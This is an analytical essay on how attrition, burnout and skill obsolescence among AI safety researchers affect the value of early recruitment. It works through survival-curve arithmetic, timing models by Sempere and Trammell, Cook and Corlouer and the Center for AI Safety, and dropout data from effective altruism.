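# Attrition, burnout and career length in AI safety, and what they do to the returns on early recruitment

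## Why trained researchers count as capital, and how that capital is lost

AI safety is technical research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Organisations in the field run courses, university groups and fellowships. A fellowship trains people through some weeks or months of supervised research or policy work. Most of the benefit these organisations hope for comes from the years people keep working after their training. Attrition, the loss of people from a field over time, cuts those years short. Some people burn out or lose their funding, while others take jobs at companies that build more powerful AI or find something they would rather do.

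A fellowship tries to build what economists call human capital, the skills, knowledge and working relationships that make a person productive in a field. Like a machine, human capital takes investment to produce, yields output for years and wears out. Depreciation is its yearly loss in value, which here means the loss of useful research capacity among people already in the field.

### Ord's argument on the timing of labour

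In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when a unit of work against human extinction and comparable catastrophes does the most good. He first gives a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of one kind of AI may later learn that another kind mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

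Waiting also wastes labour, because labour can't be stored. A funder who holds back a grant this year still has the money next year, with interest, but a researcher who does no useful work this year can't do two years of work next year. People can, however, use labour now to produce more or better labour later, and two of Ord's categories do this. The first is self-improvement, such as taking a degree at the start of a career, when the most years remain in which to use it. The second is growth, above all movement building, in which recruits go on to recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour spent early on movement building could produce a hundred hours of labour later. Such growth can run at double-digit percentages a year until the people who are easiest to reach have joined, and then it levels off. He also saw early value in checking that the whole effort is heading in the right direction,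 and in starting research that has to pass through many stages in sequence. He advised putting more of the coming decade into these activities and leaving more of the research on specific risks for the decades after.

This reasoning treats trained people as a stock, meaning a quantity that exists at a given moment, grows when recruits arrive and shrinks when capacity is lost. In *Is effective altruism growing?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts committed people, adjusted for their skills and influence, alongside committed funds and the quality of ideas. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how money and careers can do the most good, and many people came to AI safety through it. Formal timing models express the same idea in equations. Sempere (2021), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, notes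 that a movement can choose to recruit as well as to invest, whereas economists usually take a state's population as given.

A stock of trained researchers built for later use is worth only what remains of it when the field needs it. Ord counted as self-improvement only lasting gains in capacity "that require only a small upkeep", but the essay gives no figure for upkeep. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and inferred that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away, which is how long the stock would have to last.

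Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that this gives too little weight to risks that arrive early. Encouraging more people into AI safety careers could take decades to produce results, and unforeseen events could ruin the preparations in the meantime. Only people already present can work on risks that arrive soon, while many others will be able to work on later ones. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that urgent research also builds a community, which can turn to other problems if there is more time.

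The expected wait for powerful AI has shortened since 2014, when someone entering the field had to stay for 25 years or more. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He still lists training promising students in AI safety among the projects that can bring large benefits, but only after a number of years. On his median, someone who enters the field in 2026 has to stay for about twelve years.

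### Four kinds of loss

The most obvious way to lose this capital is for researchers to leave. Some give up AI safety work altogether (field exit), while others change employer and continue it (employer exit). When a researcher moves from a university group to a safety non-profit, the university loses a colleague, but the field loses perhaps a few months to disruption. An organisation's staff turnover therefore overstates the field's loss.

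Dropout figures from effective altruism can miss departures from AI safety. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, counts people as having dropped out only if they both stop engaging with the community and stop working on paths it commonly considers high-impact. Joey Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, likewise does not count a change of cause as drift. Neither would count someone who leaves AI safety to work on global poverty as a loss. Exits can also be temporary, and Todd mentions people who seemed to have dropped out but later became involved again.

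People can also stay but produce less because of illness, family duties or burnout, which is lasting exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic stress at work. A headcount doesn't measure this loss. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift* separates changes in a person's values or motivation from changes in circumstances that make the same values harder to act on. The two need different remedies, but colleagues may confuse them. A mother who replied to Savoie's post said that after she had a baby, people in the movement kept assuming she no longer cared about having a high impact. She added that news of opportunities often travelled informally, so the assumption could be self-fulfilling.

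A third kind of loss occurs when researchers keep their skills but use them for a different goal. People in AI safety worry most about moves into capabilities work, whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. A count of leavers should include such a move once, as an exit from the field. The move may also do harm that an ordinary departure does not, because the researcher's training now serves the activity whose risks it was meant to reduce.

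In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* (2020), the economist Philip Trammell described the financial version of this problem, in which a charitable fund keeps all its money but drifts from its purpose. Trammell said the yearly chance of drift acts like a rate of impatience, so a patient donor who expects drift of 5% a year should demand 5% more from waiting. From a cursory look at foundations and religious orders with well-defined aims, Trammell estimated the combined rate of drift and expropriation at about half a percent a year. The rates for people below are ten to nearly thirty times as high.

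Last, skills can lose value even when the people who have them stay in the field, which labour economists call obsolescence. Walter and Lee distinguish technical obsolescence, in which ageing or disuse erodes a skill, from economic obsolescence, in which a changed environment makes an intact skill less valuable. De Grip and van Loo's review, *The economics of skills obsolescence* (2002), also lists shifts in the structure of employment and "organizational forgetting" as causes. AI safety is highly exposed to economic obsolescence. Ord notes that there were no large language models in 2017, and he expects the core technologies to have changed again by 2035.

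The last two kinds of loss are reasons for opposite kinds of training. Ord favoured general-purpose resources because people can redirect them once it becomes clear what a threat looks like. *Human capital depreciation and education level* gives this view some support. It found, in Swiss labour-force data from 1998 to 2008, that academic education protected workers against depreciation better than vocational education did. Savoie, however, warned against spending long periods building broad capacity because it leaves attractive non-altruistic careers open. A doctorate in machine learning, for example, will probably stay useful longer than any particular safety technique, but many employers outside the field also want it.

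If the losses are independent and occur at steady rates, the rates add. Suppose 5% of researchers leave each year and the skills of those who stay become 5% less relevant. The stock then depreciates by about 10% a year, although a headcount would show only half of that loss.

### From a dropout share to a yearly rate

The leaving rate, written h, is the share of those still in the field who leave it in a given year. Statisticians call it a hazard. If h stays constant, the number of people who remain falls in proportion to itself, and the share of a group of entrants still present after t years is

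S(t) = e^(−ht).

This is the survival curve. Its half-life, the time at which S(t) reaches one half, is ln 2 / h, or about 0.693 / h.

Surveys and follow-ups seldom report h. They usually report that some share D of a group had gone after a number of years, often five. In that case 1 − D = e^(−5h), and so

h = −ln(1 − D) / 5.

Two estimates of five-year dropout from effective altruism illustrate the calculation. Savoie found a dropout share of roughly 50% among personal contacts, so h = −ln(0.50) / 5 = 0.139, or 13.9% a year. Todd derived a share of 23% from a rough estimate by the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, so h = −ln(0.77) / 5 = 0.052, or 5.2% a year. Dividing 50% by five would give 10%, which is too low because each year's leavers come from a smaller group than the year before. Because h applies continuously, the share of a group that leaves in its first full year is slightly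 below h, at 12.9% in the first case and 5.1% in the second.

| | 50% gone in five years | 23% gone in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving rate h | 13.9% a year | 5.2% a year |
| Half-life | 5 years | 13.3 years |
| Still present after 1 year | 87% | 95% |
| After 5 years | 50% | 77% |
| After 12 years | 19% | 53% |
| After 25 years | 3% | 27% |

The last two rows matter most for early recruitment. Twelve years is the distance to Ord's 2026 median, and 25 years is the short end of the range in his 2014 essay. At the higher leaving rate, almost nobody recruited in 2014 would still be at work by the start of that range.

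To stay at 1,000 researchers, a field has to recruit about 139 people a year at the higher attrition rate and about 52 at the lower one. Only the lower number could be considered small. The replacements also arrive with less experience than the people they replace.

The chance that a recruit leaves also compounds with the chance that transformative AI arrives before their work has an impact. Ord reasons that a book takes about five years to have real impact and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so a book project keeps 80% of its expected value. A person recruited today for work the field will need in five years may also leave before then. Multiplying the 80% by the share of recruits still present leaves 40% at the higher attrition rate and 62% at the lower.

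### Why the leaving rate usually falls

Assuming a constant h is convenient but almost certainly wrong, because people differ in how likely they are to leave. Those least suited to the work, or least attached to it, tend to leave first, so the remaining group increasingly consists of people who are likely to stay.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) shows how far this sorting can go even when no individual changes. In one example, 80% of a population face a constant hazard of 6% a year and the other 20% face a constant hazard of 1%, so the population at first loses 5% of its members a year. As the high-risk members leave, the overall rate falls to about 4% by year 20 and near 2% by year 50. An observer who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that people become less likely to leave the longer they stay.

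A hypothetical example shows how this affects the conversion formula. Suppose that of 100 entrants, 55 leave at a rate of 30% a year and 45 at 3%. After five years 51 remain, which the formula converts to a constant rate of 13.5% a year. At that rate, 87 would remain after one year and 26 after ten, but the true numbers are 84 and 36. A rate fitted to five-year data thus understates early losses and overstates later ones. As a result, it undervalues early recruitment if the field has ten years or more, and overvalues it if the field has only one or two.

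Time in a field may also change people, and whether it does matters in practice. If sorting explains everything, paying a poorly matched recruit to stay another year yields a year of work but no lasting attachment. Studies of ordinary jobs have found both effects. Mincer and Jovanovic used American records of men's careers from 1966 to 1976 and found that mobility drops steeply with time in a job. The drop was smaller, but still present, once they allowed for how often each man had moved before. Farber (1993), in *The Analysis of Inter-Firm Worker Mobility*, followed more than 14,000 full-time jobs held by young Americans and found that the monthly chance of a job ending rose until three months and then declined.

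These are departures from an employer, and departures from a field may follow a different pattern. An early peak in field departures would matter for the figures above, because Savoie included only people who had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months. The 50% therefore excludes anyone who tried the movement and left within weeks.

For effective altruism itself, Todd guessed that the dropout rate in years five to ten is 50% to 75% of the rate in the first five. If half of entrants leave in the first five years, 30% to 35% would remain after ten, compared with 25% at a constant rate. Todd was less sure about later years. Most people in the community were under 35 in 2020, and having children, buying houses and reaching middle age could raise the rate again.

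## How timing models count people who leave

A timing model is a formal model of when to spend money or labour on reducing a risk whose date is uncertain. Anyone who uses one to argue for early recruitment has to assume something about how long recruits will stay. Modellers who wrote about effective altruism and AI safety between 2020 and 2023 represented this in different ways. One model uses the rate at which members leave a movement, another uses the rate at which a stock of research loses value, and another uses a curve for the chance that a trainee still works in AI. The modellers guessed all the values at the time.

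### Members who leave or die

Nuño Sempere began the oldest of these models in the summer of 2020, during a research fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with Trammell as his mentor. It describes a social movement with money and members. The movement can spend its money on direct work, such as malaria nets, spend it on recruiting, or keep it invested. Members can do direct work, recruit others, or take ordinary jobs and donate part of their pay, which effective altruists call earning to give.

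At first nobody left. Sempere (2020), in *Research and Movement Building for Utility Maximizers*, let the number of members L change according to

dL/dt = F,

where F is the number of recruits per year. F rises with the money and labour that go into recruiting, with diminishing returns, and is never negative, so the movement could not shrink. Value drift did appear in this draft, but only as one possible ingredient of the discount rate, which Sempere set at 0.5% a year in the worked examples. Before the end of the month Sempere had revised the equation to

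dL/dt = −dL + F.

Here d is the leaving rate h of the previous section, with deaths added.

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) kept this term, d, for individual departures. The discount rate covers risks to the whole movement, including the chance that someone seizes its money, that its values change, or that a catastrophe ends everything. The productivity of those who stay grows at a rate γ, as it does in the wider economy.

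Sempere's 2020 simulations set d, described as value drift or death without replacement, at 5% a year. *Added constant Elasticity code*, a March 2021 update to the simulation code, sets it at 2%, though the log of an earlier run still contains the 5%. Neither number comes with a derivation. The half-life is about 14 years at 5% and about 35 years at 2%, so at 2% half of all recruits would stay for roughly a whole career. When a commenter doubted that there was any empirical reason to let labour depreciate, Sempere pointed to Todd's data on value drift, which yielded the 5.2% a year calculated earlier. Those data support 5% as a guess for effective altruism, but they are weaker support for any figure about AI safety because they leave out changes of cause.

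The effect of d on the choice between recruiting and saving comes from a simple valuation. Suppose a recruit contributes w in the first year, in money or in labour of the same value. The contribution grows at γ, the chance that the recruit is still there falls at d, and money would have earned a return r if the movement had invested it instead. Adding up all future years gives the most that the movement should pay for one more recruit:

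value of a recruit = w / (r − γ + d).

Sempere's examples used r = 6% and γ = 3%. Because recruiting has diminishing returns, if the value per recruit falls, optimal spending on recruitment falls by a larger percentage. The results below use the curvature that Sempere assumed.

| Yearly loss of members, d | Value of a recruit, in years of current contribution | Optimal spending on recruiting, relative to no losses |
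|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 100% |
| 2% | 20 | 40% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 17% |
| 10% | 7.7 | 7% |

Sempere's two settings for d, 2% and 5%, lead to quite different advice. Raising d from 2% to 5% cuts optimal spending on recruitment by 57% in every year. In the long run, it also leaves the movement 57% smaller, but membership still grows at about 3% a year with either setting, because the growth rate depends only on how fast wages rise and how fast recruiting gets easier.

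Recruiting someone now is also a poor way to secure labour for later. At a d of 5%, the labour expected from someone recruited today falls by about 2% a year, since productivity growth makes up for only part of the risk of departure. After ten years, 82% of that labour is left, while invested money has grown by about 80%. A movement that needed labour only in ten years' time would do better to save and recruit later, unless recruits were much cheaper now. The case for recruiting early therefore depends on what recruits do in the meantime, including bringing in others, and Ord's argument for early movement building relied on this.

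In the 2020 simulations, almost all members began by earning money, because investments grew faster than wages. Membership fell slightly for a while, because too few people were recruiting to replace those who left, and then began to grow exponentially.

The version with Trammell reached a different long-run result. In a sufficiently patient movement, total labour levels off at a constant size. Losses are proportional to membership, whereas recruitment in this version eventually runs into such severe diminishing returns that extra money can't raise it further. Sempere illustrated the mechanism in a comment with a movement whose members all recruit and gain ln(L) people a year between them. It stops growing where

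ln(L) = dL.

In the example's arbitrary units, the movement stops growing at 90 members when the leaving rate, d, is 5%, and at 36 when it is 10%, so doubling the rate lowers the ceiling by 60%. But whether there is a ceiling depends on the recruitment function, F. If F is proportional to the square root of labour times money, a movement with growing wealth can always buy enough recruits to outpace its losses. Sempere acknowledged that only evidence on how real movements recruit could settle which function is closer to the truth.

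Readers of the post objected that labour depreciates in the model but money does not. One of the modellers replied that losses of money would lower r. In the formula above, if money is lost at the same rate as people, the two losses cancel, and a recruit is again worth 33 years of contributions, as if nobody ever left. Attrition therefore favours saving only to the extent that people leave faster than money is lost. They probably do, given Trammell's figure of half a percent a year for foundations and religious orders. The commenter who raised the objection also guessed that money depreciates more slowly, because the most committed members control a disproportionate share of it.

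The same commenter suggested splitting members into committed and casual groups with different leaving rates. Sempere and Trammell treat all members as identical, so their d has the drawbacks of any constant leaving rate.

### Researchers and their results in one stock

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models when a funder should spend money to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is AI that can do most of what human minds can do. In the main model, a single funder decides each year how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. The chance of a good outcome is an S-shaped function of the research and influence that exist when AGI arrives. The paper concludes that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases. The actual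 rate at the time was at most 3%.

The research stock R follows

dR/dt = x^η · R^α + λR.

Here x is yearly spending on research. The exponent η is 0.3, so doubling spending raises yearly output by 23%. The exponent α sets how much existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive, and at its default of zero it has no effect. The last term is the loss, and λ is negative when the stock depreciates.

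Cook and Corlouer combine technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe models under the community's control in one variable, R, so a single loss rate has to cover both researchers who quit and papers that go out of date. They set that rate at 3% a year, with a 90% interval from 1% to 20%. The half-life of R is 23 years at the central value and ranges from 3.5 to 69 years across that interval.

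Their reasons are about knowledge. They wrote that research can become less relevant, or that people can lose it, forget it or be unable to access it. To estimate the rate, they asked what fraction of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050, and guessed between 1% and 30%. They spread these losses over 38 years, which gives 12% a year for the pessimistic guess and 3% for the optimistic one. But 2050 was only 28 years away, and using 28 gives 16% and 4%. The 3% they adopted is therefore slightly below the corrected optimistic figure. A lower rate could be justified if the stock also contains work on other topics, which might age more slowly than research on language models, but it would still include no allowance for people who leave.

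Suppose, as a rough split, that half of the stock's value lies in researchers and half in written results, and that all knowledge ages at 3% a year. If researchers also leave at 5% a year, their half loses 8% in the first year and the whole stock loses 5.5%, nearly twice the model's 3%. The loss rate would then fall as written results came to make up more of the remaining stock, and a single λ can't represent that change.

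The choice of λ matters a great deal for anything built long in advance. At a loss of 3% a year, 58% of the research capacity created in 2022 would remain in 2040, compared with about 3% at a loss of 20% a year. Cook and Corlouer tested how their results changed with the discount rate, the growth and size of the funder's capital, diminishing returns and several other inputs, but they reported no such test for the depreciation of research. A supplement from November 2022 drew nearly all the inputs at random from distributions and found that the best fixed rate of spending was 4% to 6% a year. Because λ varied along with the other inputs, this result does not isolate its effect.

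The equation for influence has the same form, plus a factor for growing competition. Influence decays at 25% a year, a half-life of 2.8 years, with a 90% interval of 15% to 300%. At 300%, half of it would be gone in about twelve weeks. Cook and Corlouer's reasons are that the developers a funder has influence over may fall behind and that new developers dilute the influence. Influence includes personal connections, so a funder would also lose some when a sympathetic employee leaves an AI company, but Cook and Corlouer do not list departures among the causes.

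Fast depreciation can favour spending early. Cook and Corlouer found a case in which a funder should spend heavily at once, even if they think AGI is about as likely to come after 2050 as before. This happens when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades fast or soon becomes expensive. Influence bought now will have faded by 2050, so it helps only if AGI comes early, but the funder can't put off preparing for that possibility. Much the same applies to recruits with a high leaving rate. Hiring them now is a poor way to provide labour for the distant future, but attrition takes away little of the work expected from them in their first two years.

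An alternate model in the appendix represents people more explicitly. In it, the funder holds a stock of "things that grow", which includes people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. The funder can run this stock down to produce direct work, such as putting safety ideas into current systems or calling in favours from policymakers. Cook and Corlouer call this crunching. The stock's growth rate starts at 40% a year and falls to 20%.

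The alternate model's inputs include no separate loss rate for this stock. The only depreciation rate is for direct work, which loses value at 50% a year, leaving 37% of it useful after two years. The model can therefore account for departures only if its growth rate is net of everyone who leaves. If the long-run 20% growth rate were gross and 5% of the stock left each year, the net rate would be 15%, and the stock would grow sixfold over twelve years instead of elevenfold.

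That difference matters for the advice. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the recommended strategy in the alternate model is to crunch at no more than about 3% of capacity a year in the early years and save most of it for the time around AGI's arrival. Cook and Corlouer say holding back makes sense as long as the movement grows faster than the probability of AGI falls. Slower net growth would leave fewer people to hold in reserve and weaken the reason for doing so.

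The parameter values are Tristan Cook's, and Guillaume Corlouer did not necessarily endorse them. Cook wrote, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." Cook and Corlouer encouraged readers to enter their own numbers in the accompanying notebook. Someone with data on departures could do that, but would first have to decide how much of R consists of people.

### The chance of staying in AI

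The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and trains researchers, published a model in 2023 that compares training programmes by the research they produce per million dollars. The model gives less weight to later research and includes an explicit chance that a trainee leaves, so it is relevant to deciding when to spend money, although it does not search for the best date.

CAIS measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work, 50 weeks of 40 hours, by a research scientist of average ability among machine-learning researchers. The scientist works at peak productivity, in the present, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to protect AI systems against inputs designed to fool them. The model converts other kinds of work into this unit. The expected output of one participant is

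QARYs = s · a · ∫ ℓ(t) · v(t) · p(t) · D(t) · S(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years.

The two constants are ability a and scientist-equivalence s, which values an hour of a PhD student's research at a tenth of a research scientist's. The integral contains the time spent on research ℓ, the relevance of the topic v, productivity relative to the career peak p, the time discount D, and the probability S that the person is still in the AI profession. CAIS calculates the integral with and without the programme and counts the difference as the benefit.

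In the simplest worked example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who starts work in two years and continues until year 60. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 58 QARYs per million dollars. The example assumes that nobody leaves and that research in year 59 counts as much as research in year 3.

The full model replaces that assumption with a survival curve in the shape of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. CAIS's write-up shows the curve in a chart and leaves its parameters to an accompanying spreadsheet and code. The shape alone has a consequence, though. If the curve is the standard logistic one, falling from one to zero, then

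S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t−m))),

where m is the year by which half have left and k sets the steepness. The leaving rate that follows is k · (1 − S(t)). It starts low while nearly everyone is still present, and it climbs towards k as they go. Data on ordinary jobs, and Todd's guess about effective altruism, point the other way, with the highest rates in the early years. A curve of this kind probably understates early departures, and those are the expensive ones in this model. With research losing 20% of its value for each year of delay, half of the value of a long, steady career lies in its first three years or so.

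CAIS reports results before and after accounting for productivity, whether people stay in AI, and time discounting. The four programmes were the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students; a summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates; a student group at a leading university, which also attracts PhD students; and research stipends for undergraduates.

| Programme | QARYs per $1 million before the three adjustments | After | Reduction |
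|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | 340 | 4.7 | 72-fold |
| Summer course | 1,000 | 19 | 53-fold |
| Student group | 2,800 | 140 | 20-fold |
| Undergraduate stipends | 18,000 | 340 | 53-fold |

CAIS applied the three adjustments together, so the table does not show how much of the reduction comes from people leaving. The discount rate could account for nearly all of it. For someone who works steadily from year 2 to year 60, discounting at 20% a year shrinks 58 years of research to the equivalent of 2.9 present years, a 20-fold reduction. For someone who starts in year 8, the reduction is 69-fold. These figures match the range in the table almost exactly, though they assume that no one leaves or has an unproductive year. A large effect from discounting also fits CAIS's explanation that Atlas lost the most because its participants start research late, and the student group lost the least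 because its PhD students start soon.

A high discount rate also makes attrition seem less important. If people left at 10% a year from the start of the programme, a rate chosen purely for illustration, the same career from year 2 to year 60 would shrink from 58 expected years of research to about 8 without discounting, a fall of about 86%. With discounting, it would shrink from 2.9 years to 1.6, a fall of 43%, because the distant years that leavers would have worked were already worth almost nothing. Someone who thinks, as Ord did in 2014, that later research is often more valuable than earlier research therefore has far more reason to worry about attrition.

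CAIS defended the 20% discount rate by noting that research topics often grow exponentially at first, so early work has an outsized influence on a field. It thought that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, might have had 20% more researchers by 2023 if it had started a year earlier. CAIS considered even 30% plausible, but acknowledged that others disagree because the best safety work may need more advanced models. The student group ranks first of the four programmes at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones. A constant leaving rate has the same effect in the integral as a discount rate, so high attrition should also favour programmes whose participants are close to doing research.

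Attrition matters more when CAIS compares training with paying researchers directly. CAIS estimated that funding an exceptionally able scientist to work on a highly relevant topic for one year produces 170 QARYs per million dollars. The benefit ends with the grant, so there is almost no time for the scientist to leave. Undergraduate stipends produce an estimated 340, but most of that comes years later. If the model overstated retention enough to halve the stipends' value, they would do no better than direct funding. The student group, at 140, is already slightly below that benchmark.

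S(t) measures staying in the AI profession, whether or not the work is on safety. When a safety researcher takes a capabilities job at an AI company, S(t) doesn't change, but the move shows up in v(t), the relevance of the topic. CAIS rates some topics at ten times the relevance of adversarial robustness and others at zero, and the charts of v(t) drop when some former students finish a PhD and move to less relevant work. Field exit in the sense used here is therefore split between the two functions. Anyone who put a measured rate of departure from AI safety into S(t) would have to take the corresponding drops out of v(t) to avoid counting some leavers twice.

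The relevance figures are also the most uncertain in the model. CAIS notes that switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact by a factor of 1,000. Any realistic correction for attrition over ten or twenty years would be far smaller. The default values came from surveys of practitioners and the judgement of CAIS staff, who described most of them as first guesses made after brief thought. CAIS did not discuss the Atlas values with that programme's main organisers because they were too busy.

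### Losses outside the equations

None of the three models has a term for burnout. CAIS's productivity curve comes closest because it lets output vary over a career, but it follows the typical career stage and does not account for someone who stays in the job exhausted. A modeller could raise Sempere's d to capture part of the loss, but members lost through d never return, while someone who burns out may recover. Cook and Corlouer's model includes an optional "fire alarm", a final period of about six months in which the funder knows that AGI is imminent. They assume that research and influence do not depreciate during this period, even though researchers would be under the greatest strain then.

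The models also spread departures evenly over time. With a d of 5%, a movement of 1,000 loses about 50 people in the first year, and never 500 at once. A field could have the same average loss if it lost nobody in most years but had a 10% chance each year of losing half its people, for example because a major funder withdrew. After twelve years, that field would have a 28% chance of still having everyone and a 34% chance of having no more than a quarter of its people left. If success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, as Cook and Corlouer assume, the range of outcomes matters as well as the average, because a field reduced to a quarter of its size may fall back to the flat bottom of the curve.

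In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that effective altruism's donors had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed the following month. A commenter on Sempere and Trammell's post had warned that the exchange's value could easily fall by 90%. The random simulations that Cook and Corlouer added at the end of November let the funder's capital fall as well as rise, but did not link such a fall to many researchers leaving.

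Finally, these models leave out any harm done by people who leave. In Sempere's model, someone who leaves the movement stops contributing, and in CAIS's, someone who moves to an irrelevant topic scores zero from then on. Suppose that ten out of a hundred recruits end up in capabilities work, where each does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, and the other 90 do safety research. The programme's net yield is then 80 researchers' worth of work, but a model that counts leavers as zero would put it at 90. Cook and Corlouer's model has a related gap. It treats safety research and AI capabilities as independent, although they noted that heavy spending on AI risk could draw attention to AI and speed up investment in capabilities. On balance, they did not expect this to change their results much.

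## How long people stay in effective altruism

Much of AI safety's early money and many of its early staff came from effective altruism, which is old enough to have a record of who stayed. Giving What We Can has pledge data from 2009 onwards, and members of the movement have traced what became of a small team from 2011, whereas most AI safety fellowships began in the 2020s. Effective altruists and AI safety researchers are overlapping but different groups. A safety researcher has to keep finding safety work, while someone can remain an effective altruist by giving away a tenth of the salary from an unrelated job.

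### Savoie's contacts

Savoie's 2018 figures cover 38 people Savoie had met about five years earlier, during Savoie's first year in the movement. They included only people who had acted on their beliefs, for example by working for one of the movement's organisations, running a local group or taking a giving pledge, and whom Savoie knew well enough to say what had become of them.

Savoie sorted the 38 people by how large a part the movement played in their lives. The 16 in the "50%" group gave away about half their income or did something comparable, such as working long hours for a charity and putting effective altruism first in most decisions. For the 22 in the "10%" group, it was one consideration among several. Five years later, 9 of the 16 and 8 of the 22 were still at their original level. The other 21 people, or 55%, had become less involved, and nobody had become more involved. Savoie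 rounded the figure to 50%. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of that size would give a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 70%. Savoie suspected that the true figure was higher, because people tend to lose touch with friends who leave a movement.

Some of these people, however, had reduced their involvement rather than left. When a reader asked, Savoie estimated that about three quarters of those who left the 50% group had moved to the 10% group. That would mean only about 2 of the 16 had left altogether, and would put complete departures across both groups at 16 out of 38, or 42%. Converted to a yearly rate, the 55% is 16.1% and the 42% is 10.9%, on either side of the 13.9% calculated earlier. The higher rate may be the better guide to research capacity, because someone who gives up a full-time job at a safety organisation and starts donating a tenth of their income is still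 a member of the movement but no longer works in the field.

Most of the people Savoie talked to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic for the long term. No single reason explained why they hadn't, though many had gone through a change such as starting a first job, moving to a new city, marrying or having children. Savoie illustrated the process with a fictional composite, a student who drifts away without ever deciding to leave. Her local group declines while she is away on an internship. She then has a hard academic year, starts a relationship with someone who doesn't share her interest and takes a consulting job to build her career.

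The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences, later interviewed about 20 people who knew the community well and asked them why committed members leave. Eleven mentioned that people can't find a way to contribute; nine mentioned poor cultural fit, disagreement over causes or personal conflict; seven mentioned a big life event; and five mentioned burnout or mental health. These are second-hand impressions, but if people do leave because there are too few suitable roles, a field that recruits faster than it creates jobs will raise its own attrition rate.

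### Todd's six data sets

Todd's 2020 review compared Savoie's numbers with five other data sets. Todd counts people as dropouts if they have left both the community and its high-impact work. The last column below converts each result to a five-year figure, assuming people leave at a constant rate.

| Group | People | Years followed | Dropped out | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's 50% group | 16 | 5 | about 13% | about 13% |
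| Savoie's 10% group | 22 | 5 | 64% | 64% |
| CEA's 2011 team | 17 | 9 | 18% | 10% |
| 2014 weekend retreat, all attendees | 69 | 6 | 14% | 12% |
| Speakers at the retreat | 24 | 6 | 4% | 3% |
| Staff at the retreat | 14 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Attendees who were not speakers | 45 | 6 | 20% | 17% |
| Community survey respondents | about 1,500 | 4 | 40% | 47% |
| Major career changes recorded by 80,000 Hours | about 27 | about 2 | 0% | 0% |
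| Giving What We Can members | – | – | 5% a year | 23% |

The retreat study has the best design. Todd and several colleagues went through the 2014 attendance list name by name, using their own knowledge and, in doubtful cases, 80,000 Hours's records. They counted people as still involved if they were doing at least as much as keeping a 10% pledge. Because they worked from the 2014 list, nobody could fall out of the sample by losing touch. The list also already marked speakers and staff, so hindsight could not influence who went into which group.

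The dropout share for the 2011 team depends heavily on who is judging. In 2018 an anonymous commenter counted 4 of the 17 as gone. Two years later Todd counted 3, even though he thought one more person had probably left in the meantime. In a group of 17, reclassifying one person changes the dropout share by about six percentage points. Most of the team were also students who volunteered perhaps five hours a week, so they were not staff in the usual sense. Todd's colleagues privately checked the early staff of another organisation and found a similar loss, about 14% over six years.

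None of the 27 people who changed careers dropped out within two years, but the true five-year dropout rate could still be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. Todd added that people may be unlikely to leave so soon after changing jobs.

The survey figure comes from *EA Survey 2018*, in which Wildeford compared different years of a questionnaire that the movement circulates widely. About 1,500 people took it in 2014. In 2018, 885 respondents said they had joined the movement by 2014, which suggests about 60% had stayed. People who had joined by 2014 but first took the survey later inflate this estimate, while members who stayed but stopped filling in surveys lower it.

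Wildeford also matched email addresses, which suggested much lower retention. Of the people who gave an address in 2015, 16% reappeared in 2017 and 15% in 2018. Only 27% of those who gave an address in 2017 reappeared in 2018, but most of the missing people had probably changed address or skipped the survey, since it's hard to believe that 73% left the movement in a year. The small drop from 16% to 15% may be more informative than either number. If members who stay are equally likely to reappear in any given year, the drop implies that about 6% left between the 2017 and 2018 surveys, although rounding alone allows anything from 0% to 12%.

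The pledge figure, the basis for the 5.2% leaving rate used earlier, has a similar problem. According to Wildeford, Giving What We Can found in 2014 that 1.7% of members resigned each year and another 4.7% stopped answering messages. The estimate therefore depends mostly on assumptions about the silent members, and it extends a single year's trend over five years.

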